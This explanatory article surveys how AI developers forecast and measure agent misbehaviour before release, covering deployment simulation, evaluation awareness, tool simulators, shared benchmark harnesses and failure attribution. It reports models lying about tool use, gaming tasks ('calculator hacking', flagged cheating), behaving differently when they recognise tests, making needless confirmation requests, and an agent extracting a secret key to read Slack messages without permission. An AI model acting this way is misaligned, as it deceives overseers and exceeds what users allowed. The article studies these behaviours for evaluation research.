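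Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern unsafe content or conversations, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concern honesty, and the judge also reads the model's chain of thought for these nine, which is the reasoning the model writes before answering. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
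|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools roughly tripled, as forecast. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The rate was forecast to fall steeply but more than tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. A forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of about three.

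Errors this large were unusual. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5×, equivalent to forecasting either 15 or about 7 cases when 10 occur.

#### Will a problem become more or less common?

For comparison, Williams and colleagues used Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test made of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. It covers nine categories, which gives 27 changes in rate over three releases. Thirteen of these changes were by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of 12 of those 13, and Challenging Prompts predicted seven.

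Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concern extremism. None of the models gave an unsafe answer to those prompts, so the test couldn't indicate a change in either direction. Excluding extremism, the simulation was correct in nine out of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven out of ten. For the 14 smaller changes, neither method did much better than chance, with eight and nine correct.

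#### The simplest guess did as well overall

A useful forecast should also beat the guess that every rate will stay the same. For GPT-5.4, Deployment Simulation scored better than that guess in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score across all 20 was no better (p = 0.66).

Williams and colleagues emphasize the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation had a smaller error than a guess of "no change" in eight of these, and in three of the nine categories that changed less. Large changes matter most for a release decision, but nobody knows in advance which rates will change. A guess of "no change" is also bound to do poorly when the comparison includes only categories that did change.

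They also report a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and actual rates over three releases. This is weaker evidence of accurate forecasting than it seems. Some misbehaviors are hundreds of times more common than others, so the previous model's rates would probably correlate well with the new ones too.

The timing of the forecasts also weakens the evidence a little. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They replaced them on April 20, after improving the software but before looking at the results. Later they corrected two mistakes, both of which favored their method. The corrected simulation still estimated rates better than the difficult prompts did in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but the team no longer counts this as a confirmatory result.

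#### New and rare misbehavior

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later detected it by running their audit on a simulated release of that model, so OpenAI could have learned of the behavior before the real release. This is only one success, and the problem was fairly common. The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds of misbehavior, but we can conclude that there were none only if the audit catches every kind with at least ten examples in the sample.

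OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behavior rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, so developers still need tests that deliberately provoke rare and dangerous failures.

### Where the forecasts go wrong

A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because people bring different conversations to the new model. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The ratio of the forecast to the actual rate then splits into two factors:

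r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first factor measures the effect of changing only the conversations, with the same model and simulated environment. The second measures the effect of changing only the environment, with the same model and source of conversations. If one factor is too high and the other too low, the errors can partly cancel.

With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5×, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was their software, which ran the model through a different system from the live product. They have since fixed this. Calculator hacking may have been especially sensitive to this difference because it depends on how the model uses a tool.

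Changes in users' conversations caused less error, probably because people asked GPT-5.4 for much the same things as GPT-5.2. Using recent conversations may reduce this error further. In the median category, the rate of misbehavior varied more from week to week for a single model than between successive models, although OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those weeks.

The result might not hold when a new model can do something the previous model could not. For example, a shop whose old agent only answered questions has no record of customers arguing with an agent that can issue refunds.

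### When a model recognizes a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can undermine any test in an artificial environment. If an agent behaves well only because it suspects it is being graded, its score doesn't reliably predict how it will behave with customers.

Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each trace and classified it as a test or real use. Two monitors searched the model's chain of thought, one for statements that it was in an alignment test and the other for "metagaming", or reasoning about how its work will be graded or monitored.

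| Measure | Real traffic | Replayed traffic | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector labels the trace a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The model mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests; 0% in capability tests |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The traditional tests included SWE-bench, a mathematics competition, private coding tasks and tests designed to provoke cheating or deception. The detector mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named `solution.py`. It also mistook some real conversations for tests, mostly those in which people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

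Replayed conversations are clearly harder to recognize than these tests. But similar rates for real and replayed traffic don't prove that a model can't distinguish them, because the detector never had to choose between a real conversation and its replay. GPT-5.2 was also replaying its own conversations, whereas a new model has to continue from an older model's replies, which might give it a clue that the conversation is a replay.

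Recognizing a test also doesn't always change a model's behavior. The detector labeled all the SWE-bench traces as tests, but metagaming appeared in only 29% of them. It appeared in 62% to 76% of the traces from the tests for cheating and deception, where the monitors also more often judged that it had influenced the model's behavior.

Later models have made evaluation awareness harder to ignore. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, includes results from Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. Mentions of being evaluated appeared in 41.1% of Apollo's samples from Astra at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Astra rarely misbehaved in one of the main tests, but Apollo did not consider low rates of misbehavior substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because of this awareness and partly because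 the testing period was short.

### Replaying an agent's tools

Replaying a chat mostly requires the text of the conversation. But an agent's next step may also depend on files, databases and network services that have changed since the original run, and one coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls. Rebuilding that environment exactly is often impractical, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems is dangerous because it could delete data or leak secrets.

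Williams and colleagues therefore use another language model to write the tools' responses, much as a simulated user writes the customer's messages. They give this tool simulator four aids:

- The original trace lets it return the same result when the new model makes the same call. It can also reproduce a temporary outage, which matters because tool failures often lead to misbehavior.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in a container, lets it run many commands and return the real output.
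- A searchable database of tool calls and responses from other conversations provides examples of what a particular tool usually returns.
- Read-only access to network services lets it look up what a request would probably have returned.

The test of the simulator used about 120,000 traces of OpenAI employees using Codex. GPT-5.4 had produced the original traces, and GPT-5.5 wrote new endings with simulated tools. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw the shared opening, followed by the two endings in random order, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time with a basic simulator and 49.5% of the time with all four aids, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

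#### Why a convincing simulation can still mislead

A simulator's response can be plausible but wrong. If the new agent tries to delete a shared folder, "permission denied" and "folder deleted" are both plausible results, but the real system would return only one of them. The agent might look for a way around a refusal but honestly report an accidental deletion, so the simulated result can determine whether the agent misbehaves.

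The judge's success rate is also an average over mostly ordinary runs. If one run in a thousand involves serious misbehavior, the simulator could get all of those runs wrong and barely change the average. The original trace helps least when the new model takes a different path, which is often what a developer wants to study. The judge and the simulator both used GPT-5.4, so they may have shared blind spots.

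Comparing rates of misbehavior is a better check. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding traces with simulated tools, the rates were similar to those in the real traces. This is evidence that the simulated environment is realistic, but it doesn't test a forecast for a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives some evidence on forecasting. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when its employees used the model, but the text doesn't give the rates needed to check how close the forecast was.

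#### GPT-6 Astra's coding forecast

OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with its new model, Astra, and with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior and Sol received 73, a difference too large to be chance. In one flagged run, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Without asking for permission, Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages.

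Evaluation awareness complicates this comparison. Astra showed it in 9.6% of the simulated runs and Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% of the original runs. Different models produced the original runs, so the simulation may not account for the whole increase. A judge mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time, which OpenAI considers more informative. But that figure measures whether the judge can recognize a simulation, and Astra may respond to different clues.

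OpenAI also compared the models on only the tasks where neither mentioned being evaluated, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. But a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. The same system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal misbehavior in its chain of thought, which the monitor uses to assign flags. Some of the drop could therefore come from less revealing reasoning, although actions such as deleting data or extracting a key are also visible in the tool calls.

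### Checking forecasts after a release

The fifth step, comparing forecasts with real use, has proved hard to maintain. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) called the forecasts experimental and warned of "sometimes significant biases". By July, OpenAI had changed its software so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's actual behavior. It promised to prioritize such checks in future.

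In the meantime, OpenAI checked the environment by having GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations. The median error was 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for misaligned behavior such as deception. To forecast changes, it now compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one:

predicted change = r(5.6 Sol → 5.5) / r(5.5 → 5.5)

If the environment exaggerates a misbehavior equally for both models, the error cancels out when they are compared, but an error that affects only the new model remains. In this comparison, OpenAI predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and judged the new rate acceptable. Its threshold for a significant change was loose enough that up to one in ten categories with no real change could pass it by chance.

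In *GPT-5.6*, the commentator thezvi welcomed the move from difficult prompts to production traffic but complained that changes in method had made many of OpenAI's measurements incompatible with earlier reports. OpenAI appears to be the only developer to have published such forecasts and checked them against private traffic, so it is unclear how well the method would work for another company's models or users.

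### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers usually can't see private conversations unless a company lets them work with its data. But they can use WildChat, a public collection of one million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Participants got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their anonymized chats.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations. The average error was 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for recent private conversations. Estimates from WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat is useful for finding roughly which problems are common, but a weak basis for choosing between two similar models.

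Outsiders also can't read OpenAI's full chains of thought. Without them, the average error for misaligned behavior rose from 2.5× to 3.1×, though this difference could be due to chance. The effect varies by category, and Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that errors roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the judge needs to know whether the model was less sure than it sounded.

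WildChat is least suited to evaluating agents. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger in six categories related to agents, such as lying about tools, than in the rest. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6× across all misalignment categories, so they probably calculated the two figures differently. Even so, short chats from 2023 are plausibly a poor guide to how an agent behaves after a hundred tool calls.

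A public collection of conversations allows comparisons between companies, which can't share their users' conversations with one another. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to look for any misaligned behavior in the responses. Eleven of the models had also been ranked using Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes conversations, and the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. Both methods may be measuring common faults, such as invented facts, instead of the rarer dangers that Petri's designers had in mind. GPT-5.4 could also have favored OpenAI's models. Sheahan and Carroll tried a different judge, but it was another OpenAI model, so they can't rule out that bias.

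## Sharing evaluation pipelines between research groups

Researchers can give the same public chat prompts to models from several companies, but testing an agent also requires tools, files and a grader. Until recently, a group that wanted to run its agent on another group's benchmark usually had to write much of the software to connect the two.

Suppose a developer wants to test Claude Code on both τ-bench and SWE-bench. τ-bench needs a simulated customer and a database check, while SWE-bench needs a code repository and a way to run its tests. Each benchmark has its own code for starting a task, carrying out the agent's actions and computing the score, so the developer has to connect Claude Code to each one separately. Anyone with a different agent has to repeat this work. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) estimates that setting up a single benchmark could take one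 person a week.

Connecting each of n agents separately to each of m benchmarks takes m × n connections. A shared task format reduces the number to m + n, because developers translate each benchmark once and connect each agent once. Harbor, which began as software for Terminal-Bench, uses such a format, and by May 2026 it supported 22 agents and more than 80 benchmarks. Connecting 22 agents to 80 benchmarks separately would take 1,760 connections, compared with 102 through the shared format. Adding another agent would take one more connection instead of 80.

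### How an adapter translates a benchmark

Shi and colleagues described this collection of translations, Harbor Adapters, in September 2026. An adapter is code that converts one benchmark's tasks into Harbor's format. Tasks in this format have the same four parts as Anchor's generated tasks: an instruction, an environment, a verifier (which Harbor calls the tests) and a reference solution.

A refund task in this format might contain the customer's request and the shop's policy, a container with the order database, a program that checks the final records, and a script that issues the correct refund.

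The adapter's developer first runs the reference solutions, all of which should pass. Many benchmarks failed this check because of faults in the originals. In SWE-Bench Pro, 24 of the 731 reference solutions failed, 15 because the code change was invalid and 9 because they ran out of time. SpreadsheetBench graded its workbooks with software that runs only on Windows, so the adapter uses LibreOffice instead. DA-Code, a data science benchmark, needed 11 corrections to its grading script before its reference answers got full marks. Without a shared adapter, every group that ran these benchmarks would have had to find the same faults or report wrong scores.

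Next comes a parity experiment. The developer runs the same agent with the same model, instructions and settings on the original benchmark and on the adapted one, usually three times each. The two average scores should agree to within the random variation between runs, which Shi and colleagues measure with the standard error:

standard error = s / √k

Here k is the number of runs and s is the standard deviation of their scores. On 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, an agent averaged 35.7% on the original version and 36.3% on the adapted version, with standard errors of 0.6 and 1.0 points. This 0.6-point difference could easily be chance. When the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the developer looks for the fault and repeats the experiment.

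Some of the benchmarks, such as exam-style science questions, had no agent because their designers sent each question straight to a model. For these, the developer adds an agent to a copy of the original benchmark so that both sides of the comparison have one.

Each adapter then goes through three reviews. A program checks the format, the documentation and the reference run. One to three trained reviewers check the translation and the parity results, and the team leader gives final approval. The reviews produced more than 10,000 comments on GitHub.

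How much a parity experiment shows depends on its agent and tasks, and Shi and colleagues often used small, cheap models. On SWE-smith, a coding benchmark, an agent built on Claude 3 Haiku solved none of 100 tasks in either version. The scores match, but they would also have matched if the adapter had made every task impossible. The experiment on Frontier-CS, a set of algorithm problems, used only 10 of 172 tasks. The agent averaged 68.9% on the original and 53.4% on the adapted version, with standard errors of 11.5 and 9.9 points, so even this gap could be due to chance.

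### How translation broke Gaia2

Gaia2 is a benchmark of 800 tasks in simulated apps where things happen while the agent is working. For example, a message might arrive halfway through a task and require the agent to change its plan. The Harbor adapter for Gaia2 passed its checks. All 800 reference solutions succeeded, and in the parity experiment Gaia2's own agent scored 6.0% on both the original benchmark and the Harbor version.

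Human reviewers later examined four Gaia2 tasks that strong agents kept failing. In all four, the verifier was waiting for simulated events that the adapter never triggered, so no agent could pass. In one run, Claude Code took 270 steps over 36 hours and received only empty notification lists.

The checks probably missed this because they didn't run the part of the adapter that was broken. The adapter has one mode that runs Gaia2's reference solutions and its own agent in the original simulation software, and another that connects agents such as Claude Code to the simulated apps through MCP. Both checks used the first mode, but the agents in the main evaluation needed the second. The parity agent also failed 94% of its tasks on both sides, so the experiment gave little evidence of whether the harder tasks still worked.

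The fault didn't affect every task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 38.4% on Gaia2 in the main evaluation, which looks like an ordinary score on a hard benchmark, so nobody could have spotted the problem without reading the traces.

Another adapter, for a benchmark of audio understanding called MMAU, gave agents a text transcript but graded them as if they had heard the recording. Agents could not properly answer questions about a speaker's emotion from the transcript. The parity scores still matched exactly, at 56.6%, probably because the agent worked from text on both sides of the comparison.

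A further problem is that adapted tasks may not work with every harness. On ResearchCodeBench, in which agents write code from research papers, all eight models scored below 1% in the command-line harness Terminus-2 but between 40.9% and 86.6% in their own companies' harnesses. Even the small GPT-5-nano reached 42.1% in Codex. Such a large gap for every model looks more like a mismatch between Terminus-2 and the adapted tasks than a lack of ability. The parity experiment had used Codex, where the scores agreed.

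A shared format saves developers from writing code for 1,760 pairs, but it doesn't guarantee that they all work. Shi and colleagues tried every model and harness on about 1% of each benchmark before the main runs. These trials catch crashes and missing scores, but a run that ends normally with a score of zero can be mistaken for an ordinary failure.

### How much 54 benchmarks overlap

Shi and colleagues' main evaluation, which also supplied the data for their comparison of models and harnesses, covered 16 configurations of model and harness. Each configuration attempted 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks three times, for a total of about 318,000 runs. These cost more than $300,000, or roughly a dollar per run. To limit the cost, Shi and colleagues sampled from the largest benchmarks. They also left out several of the adapted benchmarks closest to office work, including TheAgentCompany and the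 latest version of τ-bench, so the results are more informative about coding, research and question answering than about customer service.

On 13 of the 54 benchmarks, leading models scored above 90%. Many of the others ranked the 16 configurations in a similar order. To measure this overlap, Shi and colleagues picked benchmarks one at a time, always adding the one whose ranking was least correlated with those already chosen. After they had picked 12, every remaining benchmark had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one of the 12. They conclude that about a dozen well-chosen benchmarks capture most of the independent information in the set.

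They also used principal component analysis to look for a few underlying factors that explain most of the variation in the benchmark scores. The first factor, which they interpret as general capability, explained 67.1% of the variation. The second explained 10.1% and cleanly separated the runs in Terminus-2 from those in the companies' own harnesses.

Tasks within each benchmark also overlap. Rankings based on just three tasks from a benchmark had an average correlation of 0.923 with its full ranking. The correlation was 0.99 for WideSearch, whose tasks all involve collecting facts from the web into tables, and 0.75 for CyberGym, which tests agents on software vulnerabilities.

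However, the list of 12 is a poor guide to choosing benchmarks. A benchmark's ranking can differ from the others because it measures a different ability or because its scores are mostly noise. The first on the list, CodePDE, has only five tasks, and two others have eight and ten. ResearchCodeBench is also on the list, and its near-zero scores in Terminus-2 would make its ranking unusual whatever it measures.

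The wide range of models also makes the benchmarks look more alike than they are, because almost any reasonable test will rank GPT-5-nano below Claude Opus 4.6. Shi and colleagues also selected the three tasks per benchmark using the same 16 configurations whose ranking the tasks then reproduced, which made that ranking easier to reproduce. Somebody choosing between two leading models would need far more than three tasks. A law firm might still want a legal benchmark even if it ranks models the same way a coding test does, because it shows which legal questions the models get wrong.

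### From 6,627 tasks to 82

Few groups can spend $300,000 on an evaluation, so Shi and colleagues selected a smaller set, Harbor-Index, from the hardest tasks.

| Step | Tasks left |
|---|---|
| Main evaluation | 6,627 |
| Keep tasks that three leading models passed in at most a third of 18 attempts | 1,311 |
| Gemini 3 Flash checks whether the tests match the instructions and whether the difficulty is real | 307 |
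| Fourteen human reviewers apply the same standards | Over 110 |
| Three senior reviewers choose for difficulty, variety and interest | 100 |
| Reviewers repair faulty tasks and drop those that stay broken or become too easy | 82 |

Human reviewers found that about a third of the hardest candidates were broken. One test on long documents accepted the answer "0.304" but rejected "30.4 percentage points", although the instructions didn't ask for either form. In several tasks from the same benchmark, all 16 configurations gave the same answer, which differed from the answer key. Reviewers checked these by hand and found that the agents were right.

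Shared pipelines make it easier to find errors in the answer key. When models from three companies all give the same "wrong" answer, the key may well be wrong, but a group that tests a single agent would have less reason to suspect it.

A complete run of the 82 tasks cost between $4 and $293, depending on the model and harness, compared with an average of almost $19,000 for each configuration in the main evaluation. No configuration scored above 28%, partly because of the test's design. The tasks were chosen because earlier versions of some of the same models had failed them. The time limit was typically only 1.2 times what the fastest leading model had needed. On many tasks with a continuous score, such as making a program run faster, an agent passed only if it beat the best previous result. A pass rate of 28% is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent does ordinary work.

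### One harness for all models, or each model in its own

Projects that share benchmarks have made different choices about the harness. With the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (October 2025), a developer wraps an agent in a short Python function that takes a task and returns the agent's responses. The leaderboard's software then runs the agent on hundreds of virtual machines at once and records its cost. Kapoor and colleagues used it to complete 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, and cut evaluation time from weeks to hours. Some of their agents were built for a particular benchmark, and one general agent worked on several.

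This was needed because, on seven of the nine benchmarks, a reader comparing published scores was usually comparing different agents as well as different models. Searching earlier work, they found only two benchmarks on which anyone had tested at least four of their models with the same agent software.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) use one harness for every model and benchmark in *UniACE*. They describe each benchmark as a set of instructions, tools and environments, and keep that benchmark's own rules for success. They moved seven benchmarks into this system and ran 15 models more than 400,000 times.

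Some scores changed a lot. On database tasks from AgentBench, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 36.7% in the original software and 63.3% in the new harness. The original required the model to write its actions as text in an exact format, which it often got wrong, while the new harness offers structured tool calls. The new score is probably the better measure of database skills.

The retail tasks in τ-bench suggest that a shared harness may not be neutral. In the original results, GPT-4o scored 61.2% and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 20.0%. In the shared harness, GPT-4o fell to 28.7% and GPT-3.5 Turbo rose to 55.7%. Zhu, Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's longer outputs delayed its tool calls or broke the required format. If so, GPT-4o lost points in the new harness for behavior that the original allowed. Because the original scores came from the benchmark's own reports, other differences, such as which model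 played the customer, may also have contributed. Zhu, Li and colleagues claim only to have made the harness's influence the same for every model and visible to readers, not to have removed it.

*AgentCompass* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, lets users choose the harness. Its software keeps the benchmark, harness and environment separate, so the same coding tasks can run in a simple open-source harness or in a commercial one such as Claude Code. On one set of coding tasks in several programming languages, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44% in mini-SWE-agent and 63% in OpenHands, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77% in both. Opus therefore led by 33 points in mini-SWE-agent but by 14 in OpenHands, a difference that a table covering only one harness would miss.

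AgentCompass scores also differ from those that model developers publish. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.7 points below its official result on a research benchmark, and GLM-5.2 scored 15.0 points above its official result on SWE-Bench Pro. The team suggests that harness versions or special adjustments may explain such gaps. A higher score isn't necessarily fairer. The software's own analysis flagged 39.12% of GLM-5.2's successful runs on two coding benchmarks for behavior typical of cheating, although a flag doesn't prove that cheating produced the pass.

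In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, a general open-source framework for testing language models, including models that work as agents. Other groups have built on it. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) lists Inspect as one of three widely used evaluation frameworks and mentions a separate project that collects and publishes results from it.

| System | Harnesses in the published experiment | Size of the experiment |
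|---|---|---|
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Some made for one benchmark, plus a general one | 9 benchmarks, 9 models, 21,730 runs |
| Harbor Adapters | Terminus-2 and each company's own | 54 benchmarks, 8 models, about 318,000 runs |
| UniACE | One for everything | 7 benchmarks, 15 models, over 400,000 runs |
| AgentCompass | Several open-source harnesses and official workflows | 8 benchmarks, 7 models, 3 runs of each evaluation |

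A fixed harness suits a model developer who wants to know whether a new model is better than the last one. If only the model changed, it must account for any difference in scores within that harness. A company that plans to give its programmers Claude Code needs scores from Claude Code itself, even though those scores can't show how much of the performance is due to the model.

Companies' own harnesses are also harder to keep constant because the companies update them often. Shi and colleagues recorded the exact version of each one, such as Claude Code 2.1.81, but a buyer who installs the product six months later gets different software.

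Running both kinds of harness roughly doubles the cost but shows how much a result depends on the harness. The extra cost is worthwhile mainly when the models' scores are close.

### What is still hard to share

#### Results

Even groups that run the same benchmark often can't combine their results. LLaMA 65B, an early open-weight model, has two published scores on the exam-style test MMLU, 63.7 and 48.8, because the people who measured them used different evaluation software. Batzner and colleagues built a common format and a public database for such results. By May 2026 they had converted more than 200,000 results from 31 formats, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

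A record in their format lists who ran the test, how they accessed the model, which settings they used and what the score means. It can also hold every answer or the full trace of an agent's run. Software converts results from Inspect and two other frameworks into the format. When two groups report different scores for the same model, the database keeps both so readers can look for the reason.

The details are often missing because nobody recorded them. Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, appears in only 23% of records on average across the 31 formats. The service that ran the model is missing or unknown in 98% of all results. Batzner and colleagues deliberately accept incomplete records because a stricter rule would exclude most published results.

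They also used more detailed records to compare scores answer by answer, rerunning three models on 14 benchmarks from another public collection and checking the results against the official ones. On one benchmark, the two sets of questions differed because an update to the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows. On another, one model's official answers were blank and had scored zero, while the new run produced real answers with low scores. These benchmarks all used single questions with single replies. An agent's run can involve hundreds of steps, so such differences can arise in many more places.

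#### Live services

Model providers can change the conditions of a test without telling anyone. Kapoor and colleagues had to repair several agents after OpenAI removed an option for two models from its interface. They also found that some providers replace a model with another version under the same name, and that resellers may serve a compressed version by default. A group that repeats an experiment with identical code may therefore be testing a different model.

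Websites change too, so UniACE can replace live searches with saved copies of web pages, which give every agent the same information.

#### Cost

The companies whose models Shi and colleagues tested gave them free or subsidized access, which most research groups can't count on. Such access also makes independent testing depend partly on the companies' goodwill. Publishing complete results reduces the need to repeat expensive runs. Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing the results in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting repeated runs, failed attempts or the extra expense of agents.

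#### Private data and secret tests

A shop can't publish its customers' refund requests, but it can write them as tasks in a shared format and use them to test any connected agent on its own computers. Harbor can run tasks in containers on a local machine, so the records needn't go to an outside cloud service. The shop benefits from everyone else's work on the software, though other researchers can't check its tasks for faults.

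Publishing tasks creates the opposite problem. A Harbor task includes its tests and a reference solution, and an agent with internet access may be able to look up the answer in the public dataset. Harbor's reviewers now require developers to prevent this, for example by restricting network access or running the verifier separately. Models can still memorize published answers, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified. Shi and colleagues also released the traces of almost 794,000 runs, which anyone can use to check the results, but this put many worked solutions online.

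Keeping a test secret protects it from both problems, but other groups then have to trust its owner. Outside assessors can partly solve this. Anthropic admitted outside assessors in October 2026, and OpenAI did so in November. An assessor who works inside a company can examine unreleased models and internal systems that the company would never publish. Other groups can't repeat the assessor's tests, so they depend on how much access the company gave and how much it lets the assessor report. If assessors at two companies ran the same tasks in the same format, readers could at least compare the results without seeing either company's private data.

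## Finding why agents fail and carrying the tools into products

When an agent scores zero on a refund task, it may have misread the policy, the payment tool may have returned an error, or the verifier may have rejected a correct refund. Each of these needs a different fix, so developers read the trace to find out what happened.

### Finding the decisive error

Long traces contain many mistakes that don't matter. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked 381 errors in 50 failed runs, or nearly eight per run. Each run had one error that caused its failure. The agents later repaired 62% of the other errors, and another 7% had no effect, such as a miscount of search results that no later step used. The remaining 31% persisted to the end of the run.

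The usual definition of the error to look for comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Suppose a failed run has steps x₁ to x_N. A step is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, assuming the earlier steps stay the same and the later ones go properly. The target is the earliest decisive step:

t* = min { t : correcting x_t turns the failure into a success }

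For example, an agent opens the wrong order at step 3, quotes an amount from it at step 6 and refunds that amount at step 9. All three steps are wrong, but t* is 3.

The Who&When dataset contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The best automated method in 2025 identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the exact step in only 14.2%.

Newer models do much better. Qi and colleagues gave seven of them only the failed trace and asked for the decisive step. Claude Opus 4.6 found it in 75 of the 184 Who&When failures (41%). Their method, TrajDebug, lists errors it can support with quotations from the trace, checks whether the agent repaired each one, then picks the cause from those that still mattered. It found the decisive step in 74 of the Who&When failures. On 400 customer-service failures from τ²-Bench, it was right 52.75% of the time, compared with 52.50% for Gemini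 3.1 Pro with a simple prompt. Its advantage was larger on coding runs averaging 120 steps, where it found 21 of 86 errors and the best simple prompts found 15. Most of the progress on Who&When therefore seems to come from better models, although the two studies' methods differ too much for an exact comparison.

Some failures also have more than one reasonable explanation. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows for this and grades each diagnosis on the step it identifies, the reason it gives and the better action it proposes. A developer mostly needs a diagnosis that leads to a repair. When Qi and colleagues turned diagnoses into advice and ran the same tasks again, success rose by 10.8% on average. Advice drawn from earlier failures raised success on new tasks by 5.7%.

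### Planted errors are easier to find

Labeling failures by hand is slow, so researchers also create failures with a known cause. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failures made this way. Its developers injected an error into one step of a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. *AgenTracer* (2025) had already used this method, and had also corrected steps in failed runs to see which correction made them succeed.

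In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small statistical model to rank the steps of a run by their wording. It found the planted error in 90.86% of 6,257 text-based runs from Who&When Pro. When they trained and tested it on 218 natural failures from TraceElephant, a benchmark introduced in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), it found the error in only 27.06%. Two similar methods found it in 18.81% and 11.01%. Length explains part of the drop, since the planted failures average six records per run and the natural ones average 27.

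Planted errors can also leave marks that make them easy to spot. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 runs of a text-game agent from Who&When Pro. The way the developers injected the errors made the agent's written reasoning stop after the faulty step. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning identified the faulty step in 99.7% of runs, while GPT-4.1, which read the runs, identified it in 58.8%.

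Xu and Gao also trained four judge models on these labels. All four scored at least 99.7%, but they lost between 31 and 99 points when extra reasoning after the error removed the telltale gap. Judges without this training lost at most 9 points. A company that chose a trained judge for its near-perfect score could find it useless on the company's own traces, which have no such gap.

A classifier that saw only the words of the current step beat GPT-4.1 on planted errors in another benchmark, AFTraj (65.7% to 48.1%), but lost on natural ones (20.0% to 54.5%). Anyone choosing a diagnostic tool for a product should look at its results on natural failures.

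### Agent, task or environment?

Sometimes an agent makes the decisive error because its instructions are wrong. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), an agent is instructed to send invoices under $50,000 through the standard payment process, but the company's current policy sets the limit at $25,000. The agent therefore sends a $45,000 invoice through that process, and the invoice skips a required review. The right fix is to update the instructions.

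An engineer can see this only if the trace includes what the agent received. Who&When records only the agents' outputs, which can leave the cause ambiguous. TraceElephant adds the inputs, tool interactions and configuration, and provides an environment for rerunning the task. According to *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), the fuller traces improved diagnosis by up to 76.5%.

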